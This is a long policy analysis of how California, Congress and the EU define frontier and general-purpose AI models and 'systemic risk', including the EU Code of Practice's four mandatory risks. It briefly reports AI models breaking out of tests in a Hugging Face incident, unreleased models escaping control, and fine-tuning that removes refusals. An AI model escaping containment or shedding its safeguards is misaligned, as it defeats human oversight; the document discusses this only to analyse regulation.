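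The public learned of the break-in anyway, because Hugging Face and then OpenAI disclosed it. A mandatory report might have added little, since it only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

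Arnold and Llerena think the act's design is backwards. Officials often cannot tell whether an event involved deception or increased the risk of catastrophe until they have investigated it, and reports are meant to let them investigate. Arnold and Llerena would require a basic report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or exposes a security failure. The act's narrow categories could then trigger more demanding disclosures. Companies would have to report more often under this rule, so Arnold and Llerena would allow slower deadlines for less urgent events and keep sensitive details confidential.

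### What the state laws have revealed so far

Published safety frameworks are the law's most visible result, but they are weak evidence of its effect. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic pointed out that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted such policies. The law now requires a large developer to follow its own framework and to publish a justification within 30 days if it makes a material change. Better evidence would be a case in which a company wanted to weaken its framework and did not, or did so and had to explain why.

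*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative research institute AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, also approves of the approach. Singer and colleagues say that lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The group adds that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to build up its capacity to evaluate models.

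By that standard, the first year was disappointing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders cannot easily check, because incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency office's first annual report, which will contain anonymous, aggregated information about incidents, is due in 2027.

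Outsiders can learn even less about unreleased models. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, and defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. One of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so the public had no such report on it. Large developers must send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the act sets no minimum standard for an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty rewards a company for assessing less.

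The act also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and the two developer categories. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria resemble Schuett's requirements for a legal definition. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but now only the legislature can change the definitions.

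The department's instructions call for a definition that "applies to foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" rather than to dangerous models. Such a definition has the same weakness as other relative definitions, because raising the threshold to follow the frontier would exempt older models that are still dangerous.

Newsom has since moved towards the kind of law he vetoed. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state should set baseline safety standards, require independent testing, expand incident reporting and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom had already signed bills creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a register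 of AI auditors. The recommendations are not yet law. They would extend the baseline standards to all AI companies, so less would depend on the definition of "frontier model".

### The federal contest

Congress has not settled on its own definition. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. A federal definition could therefore replace the states' wording, and perhaps the duties their laws impose.

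Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a bipartisan discussion draft on his website called the Great American AI Act, which uses California's definition of a frontier model. On 23 July 2026, he introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with members of both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size. Neither proposal has become law.

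The FRONTIER Act would tie coverage to a company's spending on AI research and development, which is closer to New York's original test than to California's. It could cover a start-up with little revenue and a huge research budget, but not a retailer with huge revenue and a small AI team. This answers both objections that Newsom's expert group made to measures of company size, at least for developers that spend heavily, but a small team that distilled a dangerous model cheaply would still not be covered.

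The White House has preferred a voluntary review of advanced models before release. In late July, the framework was reportedly close to final, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed "what counts as a frontier model" among the open questions, along with whether the review was truly voluntary. The definition matters more if the review is not truly voluntary, because companies that would face trouble with the government for declining need to know which models it covers. In November, Newsom's office still described Washington's approach as mainly voluntary.

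In October, David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, renewed the argument over the threshold by attacking a draft bill that set it at 10²⁵ operations and that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for companies truly at the frontier.

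Sacks is probably right about the start-ups if the threshold depends on compute alone. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in 2024, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price is likely to keep falling. A supporter of the lower threshold could answer that it would catch some of the efficient and distilled models that a threshold of 10²⁶ misses, including the distilled model in the table above. The bill could also spare start-ups by adding a condition on revenue or research spending, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do. Lowering the threshold would then mainly add smaller models from companies that are already large.

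## "General-purpose AI": how the European Union chose its category

The European Commission started from the uses of AI, whereas American lawmakers started from the most powerful models and argued about where to draw the line. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act placed most duties on companies whose AI systems served a listed high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants or assessing people for loans. A language model that could do both and also write poems had no particular purpose, so it did not fit the scheme. Negotiators tried several terms for such models over the next three years before settling on "general-purpose AI model".

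### A law built on intended purpose

The proposal gave most of its duties to the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. A system's "intended purpose" was the use the provider described in its instructions and advertising. Suppose an American developer sells access to a general language model, and a Dutch recruitment company turns the model into a tool that ranks job applicants. Under the 2021 text, the recruitment company would have been the provider of a high-risk system and would have had to document it, test it and check the quality of its training data. The developer would have had none of these duties, although only the developer would have known what the training data contained.

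The first attempt to deal with general models confirmed this result. In November 2021, Slovenia held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate laws, and drafted the compromise texts. It proposed a recital explaining that general-purpose systems, such as those for translation or answering questions, "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". They would stay outside the Act unless someone used them for a high-risk application, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). Developers of general models would have gained certainty, while the smaller companies that built on those models would have carried the whole burden of compliance.

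A commenter in an online discussion, *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, called the Council's change "a double-edged sword". It would let companies avoid assessments for the systems that most needed them. But once the law named general-purpose systems as a category, lawmakers could write requirements for them without burdening anyone else.

France did this six months later. Its May 2022 text deleted the Slovenian article and brought into scope general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems", as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports. The recital, in the Council of the EU's version (2022), justified this by the need for "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". The American developer would have had to meet some of the duties for high-risk systems and help the recruitment company meet the rest.

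Under the Czech presidency's later text, also from the Council of the EU (2022), the requirements would not apply directly to general-purpose systems. The Commission would first study their likely effects and then adopt a separate act on how to apply them. The Council kept this approach in the position it adopted in December 2022, which Futurium's *Council of EU* summarises. A developer could also avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' associations, still objected that broad rules for general-purpose AI defied "the logic of the risk-based approach". The objection described the problem fairly, because a law that classifies products by use cannot easily classify a product before anyone has chosen its uses.

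### Stanford's "foundation model"

The European Parliament took the term "foundation model" from Stanford, where Rishi Bommasani and more than 100 colleagues introduced it in a report in August 2021. They thought "language model" was too narrow, because the same methods worked for images and other data. They also considered "general-purpose model", the phrase closest to the one the EU later chose, but rejected it because it did not convey that such a model is unfinished and that others have to adapt it.

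Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" to convey this. A foundation is incomplete, but many things can be built on it, and a bad one weakens them all. The researchers added that nobody yet understood how good a foundation these models were.

Critics replied that the word "foundation" was an overstatement. At a Stanford workshop that month, the Berkeley computer scientist Jitendra Malik called the models "castles in the air" with no foundation, because they learned language without any experience of the physical world it describes. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two longstanding critics of current methods, asked why anyone would choose such a grand name while admitting they were unsure of the foundation's quality. Other researchers suspected that Stanford was putting its own label on other people's work.

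The critics were right that "foundation" can sound like praise, but the Stanford group could answer that people also build on bad foundations, which is a reason to inspect them. The name suited a legislature that wanted to impose duties on whoever supplied the underlying model.

### Parliament's version and the three governments' objections

ChatGPT came out a few days before the Council adopted its position, and by the time Parliament voted in June 2023, millions of people were using it. Parliament defined a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data at scale, is designed for generality of output, and can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks. California's SB 53 now uses almost the same three conditions.

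Every developer of a foundation model would have had duties, however its customers used the model and even if anyone could download it for free. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, document their models and register them in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These rules would have benefited the recruitment company, authors and artists. Small developers and those who gave their models away would have been among those to lose out.

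In November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper, arguing that risk lay in the application of AI, not in the technology, and that the Act should regulate only applications. They proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct and publish information about their models, at first without sanctions for breaking the codes. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two young companies that hoped to compete with American companies, had lobbied against strict rules for models.

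The three governments had a principled case, since the same model can write a poem or rank applicants. But their proposal would have left the recruitment company dependent on its supplier's voluntary disclosure. Even if the company tested its own tool for bias, it could not determine from outside what data the supplier's model was trained on.

Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) from that week exempted openly licensed models from most duties, which helped companies such as Mistral. Developers of other general models would have to document them. Only developers of models "with systemic risk", a higher tier, would also have to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Parliament had wanted to require more developers to reduce risk, but most of them would not have to under the compromise.

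The table shows how each text would have applied to the American developer and the Dutch recruitment company. The recruitment company would have had duties for its high-risk tool under every text.

| Text | Term for the general product | Duties of the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None | None |
| Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | General purpose AI system | None |
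| French presidency, May 2022 | General purpose AI system | Some of the duties for high-risk systems, and cooperation with customers |
| Council, December 2022 | General purpose AI system | To be set later; none if the developer excludes high-risk uses in good faith |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Foundation model | Risk reduction, documentation, registration |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Foundation model | Codes of conduct, at first without sanctions |
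| Final Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | Documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data; more in the higher tier |

The final term joined the Council's "general-purpose" to Parliament's "model". The choice was probably diplomatic, since each side could recognise its own text in it, but it also fitted the Act, which sorted systems by purpose, because the new category was for models without a specific one. The term also avoided the argument about whether anyone should build on these models.

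The change from "system" to "model" mattered more than the change of adjective. A "model" is only the trained component inside a product, so the final term points to the company that trained it. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) made the same change in their voluntary guidance for developers, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. They replaced most mentions of "general purpose AI systems" with "GPAI/foundation models" because they were more concerned with the upstream model than with the products built on it.

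The choice of "model" also affected who would enforce the rules. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Spanish presidency of the Council of the EU told governments that rules for models would need "a new more centralised system of oversight". This became the AI Office, part of the Commission. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) says the law now regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

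### Article 3(63), phrase by phrase

The definition is a single long sentence, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces.

| Words | Effect |
|---|---|
| "an AI model" | Leaves a key term open, because the Act defines "AI system" but not this. |
| "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale" | Gives an example, not a condition, because the word "including" introduces it. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, such as the next word, so people do not have to label the data. |
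| "displays significant generality" | States the central condition, without a measure of it. |
| "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" | Looks at what the model can do, not at what its developer intends. The number of tasks and the standard of competence are open. |
| "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" | Treats a free download and paid online access alike. |
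| "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications" | Requires only that others could build on the model, not that they have done so. |
| "except AI models that are used for research, development or prototyping activities" before release | Leaves room for experiments. |

Parliament defined a foundation model as one that people could adapt to many tasks, whereas Article 3(63) requires a model to already perform many tasks "competently". The difference matters for a model that has just finished pre-training, which can continue any text but does not reliably follow instructions. Such a model clearly fits Parliament's definition, but a lawyer could dispute whether it performs any task competently. Recital 98 of the Act reduces this doubt, since it says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as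 general.

By Schuett's standards for legal definitions, the text is easy to understand but neither precise nor practicable. A developer whose model translates, summarises and classifies documents cannot tell from it whether three tasks count as a wide range.

### A number for generality

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) were meant to make the definition usable two weeks before the duties began to apply. The Commission decided that a list of tasks was not feasible and chose a test that a developer could easily check. A model should count as general-purpose if both of these are true:

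- Its training took more than 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the threshold for the systemic-risk tier.
- It can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

The Commission's reason for the second condition is that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators perform fewer kinds of tasks, but the Commission included them because their output is flexible.

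In its draft for public consultation, the Commission first proposed a lower threshold of 10²² operations (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). It had based the draft partly on small models that universities and non-profit groups had trained for research. It then decided that these models were not typical of what the Act should cover, and raised the threshold tenfold.

The Commission meant its threshold of 10²³ training operations to match the recital's figure of a billion parameters, but the match is loose. One of its eight examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that falls below the threshold because its training took only 7.5 × 10²² operations. Another example has just 600 million parameters but is above the threshold, because its developer trained it on so much text that the training took 1.3 × 10²³ operations.

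The Commission calls the criterion "indicative", so a model above the threshold is excluded if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and an unusually versatile model below it is included. The guidelines give several examples of models trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold, that fall outside the category. Models that play chess or predict the weather do not meet the criterion's output requirement. Models that transcribe speech or sing lyrics on request do meet it, because transcripts are text and singing counts as speech, but they are excluded because each does only that one task.

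So the number settles the ordinary cases, but specialised models still have to be judged by the range of tasks they can perform. This division is reasonable, because most developers of large chatbots can tell where they stand without a lawyer, and the developer of a transcription model can refer to a published example. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has promised to base its enforcement on them.

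### When a customer becomes a provider

Many companies download a model and train it further on their own data, a practice called fine-tuning. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission says this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one third of the compute used for the original training.

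Suppose the Dutch recruitment company downloads a model with 8 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The company fine-tunes all the parameters on 2 billion tokens of CVs and job advertisements. At six operations per parameter and token, the figures are:

| Quantity | Operations |
|---|---|
| Original training | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One third of the original training | 2.4 × 10²³ |
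| The company's fine-tuning | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The fine-tuning used 1/7,500 of the original compute, so the company is not the provider of a general-purpose model. It would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to become one. It is still the provider of a high-risk system, because ranking applicants is a listed high-risk use.

If the company could neither learn nor estimate the original compute, its threshold would instead be a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²², which it would reach after about 700 billion tokens. A supplier that keeps this model's compute secret therefore lowers the threshold for its customers by a factor of seven. For a model in the systemic-risk tier, the fallback is a third of 10²⁵. A company that exceeded that threshold would also take on the duties of the higher tier. In the ordinary tier, it would only have to document its own changes and the data it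 had added.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". That is good for small companies, which would otherwise have to document models they did not make. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. A short round of fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, which would greatly change its risk, while using only a tiny fraction of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still treat the person who did this as a provider, because the threshold is only indicative, but nobody could have predicted that from the amount of compute used.

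### What the category brought into view

Under the 2021 proposal, the recruitment company would have had to answer for training data it had never seen. It can now ask for documentation that the developer must keep up to date, and complain to the AI Office if the developer breaks the rules. Developers must also publish a summary of a model's training data, which authors can consult. This applies to open models too, because they are released with their parameters but not necessarily their training data. A licence that requires special permission above a certain number of users does not qualify for the open-model exemption, and Meta's Llama licences have had such a condition.

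These rights exist on paper, but early practice was poor. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that by August 2026 many developers had published only cursory information about their training data, or none.

The category does little about powerful narrow models. A tool that designs proteins produces sequences of amino acids, which are not on the Commission's list of outputs, and it probably has too few other uses to count as general. That also keeps it out of the systemic-risk tier, which contains only general-purpose models. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention protein design either. Excluding narrow models makes sense for chess programs, but a model with few abilities is still dangerous if one of them is dangerous.

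When another narrow tool caused public outrage, lawmakers wrote a separate rule for it. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers apps designed for this purpose and general image generators that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. For this rule, the drafters returned to regulating systems by what they do, regardless of how general the underlying model is.

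AI agents cause a different difficulty. Suppose a company assembles an office assistant from one developer's model for planning, another's for writing code, and a set of tools for email and payments. Each developer documents its own model. The company is the provider of the combined system, but the strict duties for systems depend on a high-risk purpose, and a general assistant may not have one. This is the problem of 2021 again, now for systems assembled from several models. Developers in the systemic-risk tier do have to consider how their models could cause harm in other people's products, but each may not know about the other's model. The experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues with teams of agents suggest that documents about the components will not show how the combined system behaves.

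### The amendments and the first requests

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the first revision of the Act, was adopted in July and left the 2024 definition in Article 3(63) unchanged. Its only changes to the Act's list of definitions concerned "safety component" and company sizes.

The same regulation gave the category new consequences but kept the conditions for belonging to it, the reverse of what legislators did in Thomasson's example of marriage. The AI Office alone now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. If the American developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise it. A national authority still supervises the recruitment company's tool, because it is built on someone else's model.

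The amendments also postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, including hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The developer that the 2021 proposal left out therefore has enforceable duties 16 months before the recruitment company, which that proposal was written for, has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

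The AI Office began enforcement quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the providers. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them. The requests come before any formal investigation.

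The requests give a first idea of how officials use the category, though they did not change its scope. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, including developers that had not published the required summary of training data. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, such as how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model and how much access they give outside testers. The Commission therefore seems to use the broad category mainly to get information about data, and to look for danger in the much smaller tier above it. Without the list of recipients, outsiders cannot check whether the Commission also wrote to borderline cases, such as developers of video generators.

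The safety questions followed a summer in which models broke out of tests. These incidents raised doubt about the last phrase of Article 3(63), which makes an exception for research and development. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that this exception may leave unreleased models outside the Act, although these were the models that had escaped control. The duties fall on a provider that places a model on the market, and a model still in testing has not yet been placed on the market.

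The Commission's guidelines make the gap smaller than this suggests. In its view, a model's life begins with its main training run, and the duty to assess systemic risk covers all of that life, including the time before release. The Commission also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a service it sells. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, whereas California's emergency office decided that the same event did not meet its reporting threshold. But one of the two models involved was already public, so the notification does not show what would have happened if both had been experimental. A developer that kept a model only for research and never meant to sell it would have a good argument that Article 3(63) does not cover the model.

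## "Systemic risk": from banking to the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model has to assess and reduce large-scale dangers only if the model is classed as having "systemic risk". The term comes from banking, where it means the danger that one failure will spread through connected institutions and disrupt the whole financial system. EU lawmakers applied it first to online platforms and then to AI, and each time they kept less of the idea of spreading failure. An international group of experts used it for job losses, market concentration and environmental damage. The guidance that most leading developers follow under the Act does not include any of those three among the risks they must always assess.

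### How regulators single out a bank

Suppose Bank A fails while owing €50 million to Bank B, which has only €40 million of capital to absorb losses. Bank B then fails too, even though its borrowers were repaying their loans, and this puts its lenders in trouble. Failure can also spread between banks that owe each other nothing. A bank that urgently needs cash sells its bonds, the price falls, and every other bank that holds the same bonds loses money. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, losses and panic spread through financial markets in both of these ways, and several governments had to rescue banks.

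A well-run bank can therefore carry systemic risk if many others depend on it, while a reckless one may carry very little if few do. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, has turned this idea into a score with five equally weighted categories. They are the bank's size, its links to other financial institutions, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity, and its business across borders. In each category, supervisors work out the bank's share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. The score is the average of the five shares:

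S = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5

A bank with shares of 2%, 1.5%, 1%, 2.5% and 1% scores 1.6%, the average of the five. This is above the 1.3% threshold, so the bank counts as a "global systemically important bank" and must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. Supervisors can also add a bank below the threshold if they judge it important enough. The score is meant to estimate how much damage a bank's failure would do to everyone else, and it doesn't measure how likely the bank is to fail.

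### From banks to platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and to reduce them. A service counts as very large if at least 45 million people in the EU use it each month, which is about a tenth of the population. The law never defines systemic risk. It lists four groups of harm instead:

- the spread of illegal content
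- damage to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression
- damage to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, children or people's well-being

Bank supervisors worry that a bank will fail, but a social network can damage an election while working as intended. A single platform also reaches tens of millions of people directly, so the harm doesn't need to spread from one platform to another. Lawmakers kept the idea that some companies are so large that their problems affect everyone, and the practice of naming those companies and giving them extra duties. This is reasonable for social networks, because the harm they can do depends heavily on how many people use them.

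### What Article 3(65) requires

The AI Act defines "systemic risk" in three parts. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reproduce the definition in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* and point out that it departs from the financial meaning.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole". It must also be a risk that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", for example from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

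The reference to the value chain in the AI Act's definition comes closest to the banking sense of systemic risk, because a fault in one model can appear in thousands of products. But it describes harm that spreads from a supplier to its customers. In a financial crisis, harm also spreads among institutions that depend on one another, and it need not start with any single one of them.

If ten European banks used the same AI model to decide when to sell bonds, an update might make all ten sell on the same morning. Any financial regulator would call that a systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), a lawyer would first have to show that the risk was specific to the most advanced capabilities, even though a much weaker model shared by the same banks could have caused the same sell-off. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act fills part of this gap by letting supervisors directly oversee a technology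 supplier that many financial companies depend on and could not easily replace.

The meaning of "specific" is also unclear within the Act. The Commission's guidelines, in a copy published by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Yet Recital 110, which explains the definition, lists harmful bias, disinformation and damage to privacy alongside weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. Weak models have produced biased text and false news for years. Either the recital includes risks that the definition excludes, or "specific to" has a looser meaning, such as "made considerably worse by".

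The recital supports the looser meaning, since it describes systemic risks as ones that "increase with model capabilities and model reach". A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so a developer could still argue for the strict meaning. The July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the definition.

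Recital 110 ends its long list of risks with an event that sets off "a chain reaction" and harms an entire city, field of activity or community. This is the closest the Act comes to the financial meaning of "systemic risk".

### What researchers count as systemic

While the EU was preparing guidance on these duties, Uuk and colleagues reviewed how academics describe systemic risks from AI. They searched Web of Science, Scopus and a legal database for papers that mentioned AI together with a phrase for large-scale harm. In test samples, about 25% of the results were relevant when they searched for fixed phrases such as "systemic risk" and "catastrophic harm", compared with about 13% for loose combinations of words. The fixed-phrase search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three reviewers independently screened every title and abstract, read 112 documents more closely and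 kept 86.

From these they drew 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. They also listed 50 sources of risk. Some of these would be familiar to a bank supervisor, including dependence on a few suppliers, networks in which a fault in one part cascades through the rest, and "algorithmic monoculture", in which so many people rely on the same model that its failure affects them all at once.

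The range of categories partly reflects the search, which could include papers that discussed "existential risk" or "societal impact" without using the phrase "systemic risk". The 13 categories are therefore better evidence of what academics consider large-scale harm than of what they mean by "systemic". For this first version, Uuk and colleagues also read the papers rapidly and did not judge how plausible the risks were. Some categories fit the Act's definition poorly. Harms to non-humans, including the suffering of animals and possibly of AI, would rarely have a significant impact on the EU market, and "governance" is mainly a reason why other harms go uncorrected.

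Uuk and colleagues also observed that systemic harms from AI are usually cumulative and resemble climate change more than a sudden accident. If so, testing a model before release will miss many of them, because they depend on what millions of people do with AI over several years.

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, used the word in a similar way. It sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Under the last heading it discussed broad effects of AI's spread through society: disruption of the labour market, a widening gap between countries in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, environmental damage, loss of privacy, and copyright infringement. The 2026 edition kept the heading but used it for effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

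This usage is closer to the banking sense of the term than the AI Act's is. Nobody could tell from one model's test results whether AI will put a million people out of work, just as nobody could have predicted the 2008 crisis from one sound bank's accounts.

### Four risks that developers must always assess

A developer in the higher tier has to turn Article 3(65) into a list of things to test. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the EU's AI Office, provides such a list. Signing the Code is voluntary, but its list matters more than that suggests because most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The European Parliament's research service also notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested a formal technical standard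 for general-purpose models.

The final Code of July 2025 names four risks that signatories must assess for every model in the tier:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model makes such attacks or accidents easier to cause or more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on a power grid.
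- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting from the broad types of harm in Article 3(65). The developer decides which of these other risks its model poses and whether they are systemic. A company could conclude in good faith that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination and go no further, but it could not skip the tests for whether the model helps with weapons. The Code also lists cascading effects as one of several features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic, but a risk can qualify without them.

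The table compares the Code with the other lists.

| Harm | AI Act, Recital 110 | International report of 2025, under "systemic risks" | Uuk and colleagues | Code of Practice, always assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes | No, under malicious use | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No, under malicious use | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | No, under malfunctions | Yes | Yes |
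| Manipulation and disinformation | Yes | No, under malicious use | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination | Yes | No, under malfunctions | Yes | No |
| Loss of privacy | Yes | Yes | Within fundamental rights | No |
| One failure that spreads widely | Yes | Yes | As a source of risk | No |
| Job losses | Not named | Yes | Yes | No |
| Concentration of markets or power | Not named | Yes | Yes | No |
| Environmental damage | Not named | Yes | Yes | No |

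The international report's systemic risks and the Code's four have no item in common. Bengio led the report and chaired one of the Code's working groups, so ignorance of the other usage can't explain the difference. The report covers the Code's four risks under its other two headings, so the two documents differ mainly in which dangers they call systemic, not in what they treat as dangerous. A minister who had read the report could easily think, wrongly, that the EU's rules on "systemic risk" from AI deal with unemployment.

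### The argument over what to leave out

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed six compulsory risks. Four were earlier versions of the compulsory risks in the final Code. The other two were large-scale illegal discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research, which could speed up development in unpredictable ways. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of further risks for developers to consider. The final Code treats automated AI research as a capability that can lead to risks, without making it a compulsory risk.

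Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission that month. They argued that it was dangerous and undemocratic to let developers choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, because a code of practice would then narrow a law that elected legislators had agreed. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because it thought the Code did too little to protect reliable information. Large technology companies, by contrast, had pressed for a lighter Code in general, and Meta later refused to sign even the final version.

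The best argument for the shorter list comes from the definition. If a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, help with designing a pathogen easily qualifies because weak models can't provide it, but ordinary bias doesn't qualify. Developers also had better tests for the four risks than for others, such as damage to democracy. And the Act has separate rules for hiring tools and other systems that are likely to discriminate.

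The parliamentarians could answer that Article 3(65) refers to fundamental rights and Recital 110 mentions discrimination, so the legislators plainly had both in mind. The delay to the Act's duties for hiring tools also weakens the argument that other rules cover discrimination, because it leaves those tools to older equality and data protection laws until December 2027.

To limit the damage from omissions, the preamble to the third draft (Digital Watch, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025) has signatories recognise that a gap in the Code does not release them from the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. But in practice, a safety team with a deadline will start with the four risks it must test for, and may have little time left for the others.

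The four risks have also shaped the work of officials. In June 2026, the Commission appointed a scientific panel to advise on enforcement and warn of systemic risks. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had questioned the origins of "frontier AI" in 2023. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the subjects the panel discussed on 23 November for its first work: evaluations, cyber risk, "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks", chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. Evaluations are a method, and the other subjects are the Code's four risks plus "socio-technical risks", which could include discrimination or dependence on shared models, depending on how the panel interprets the term.

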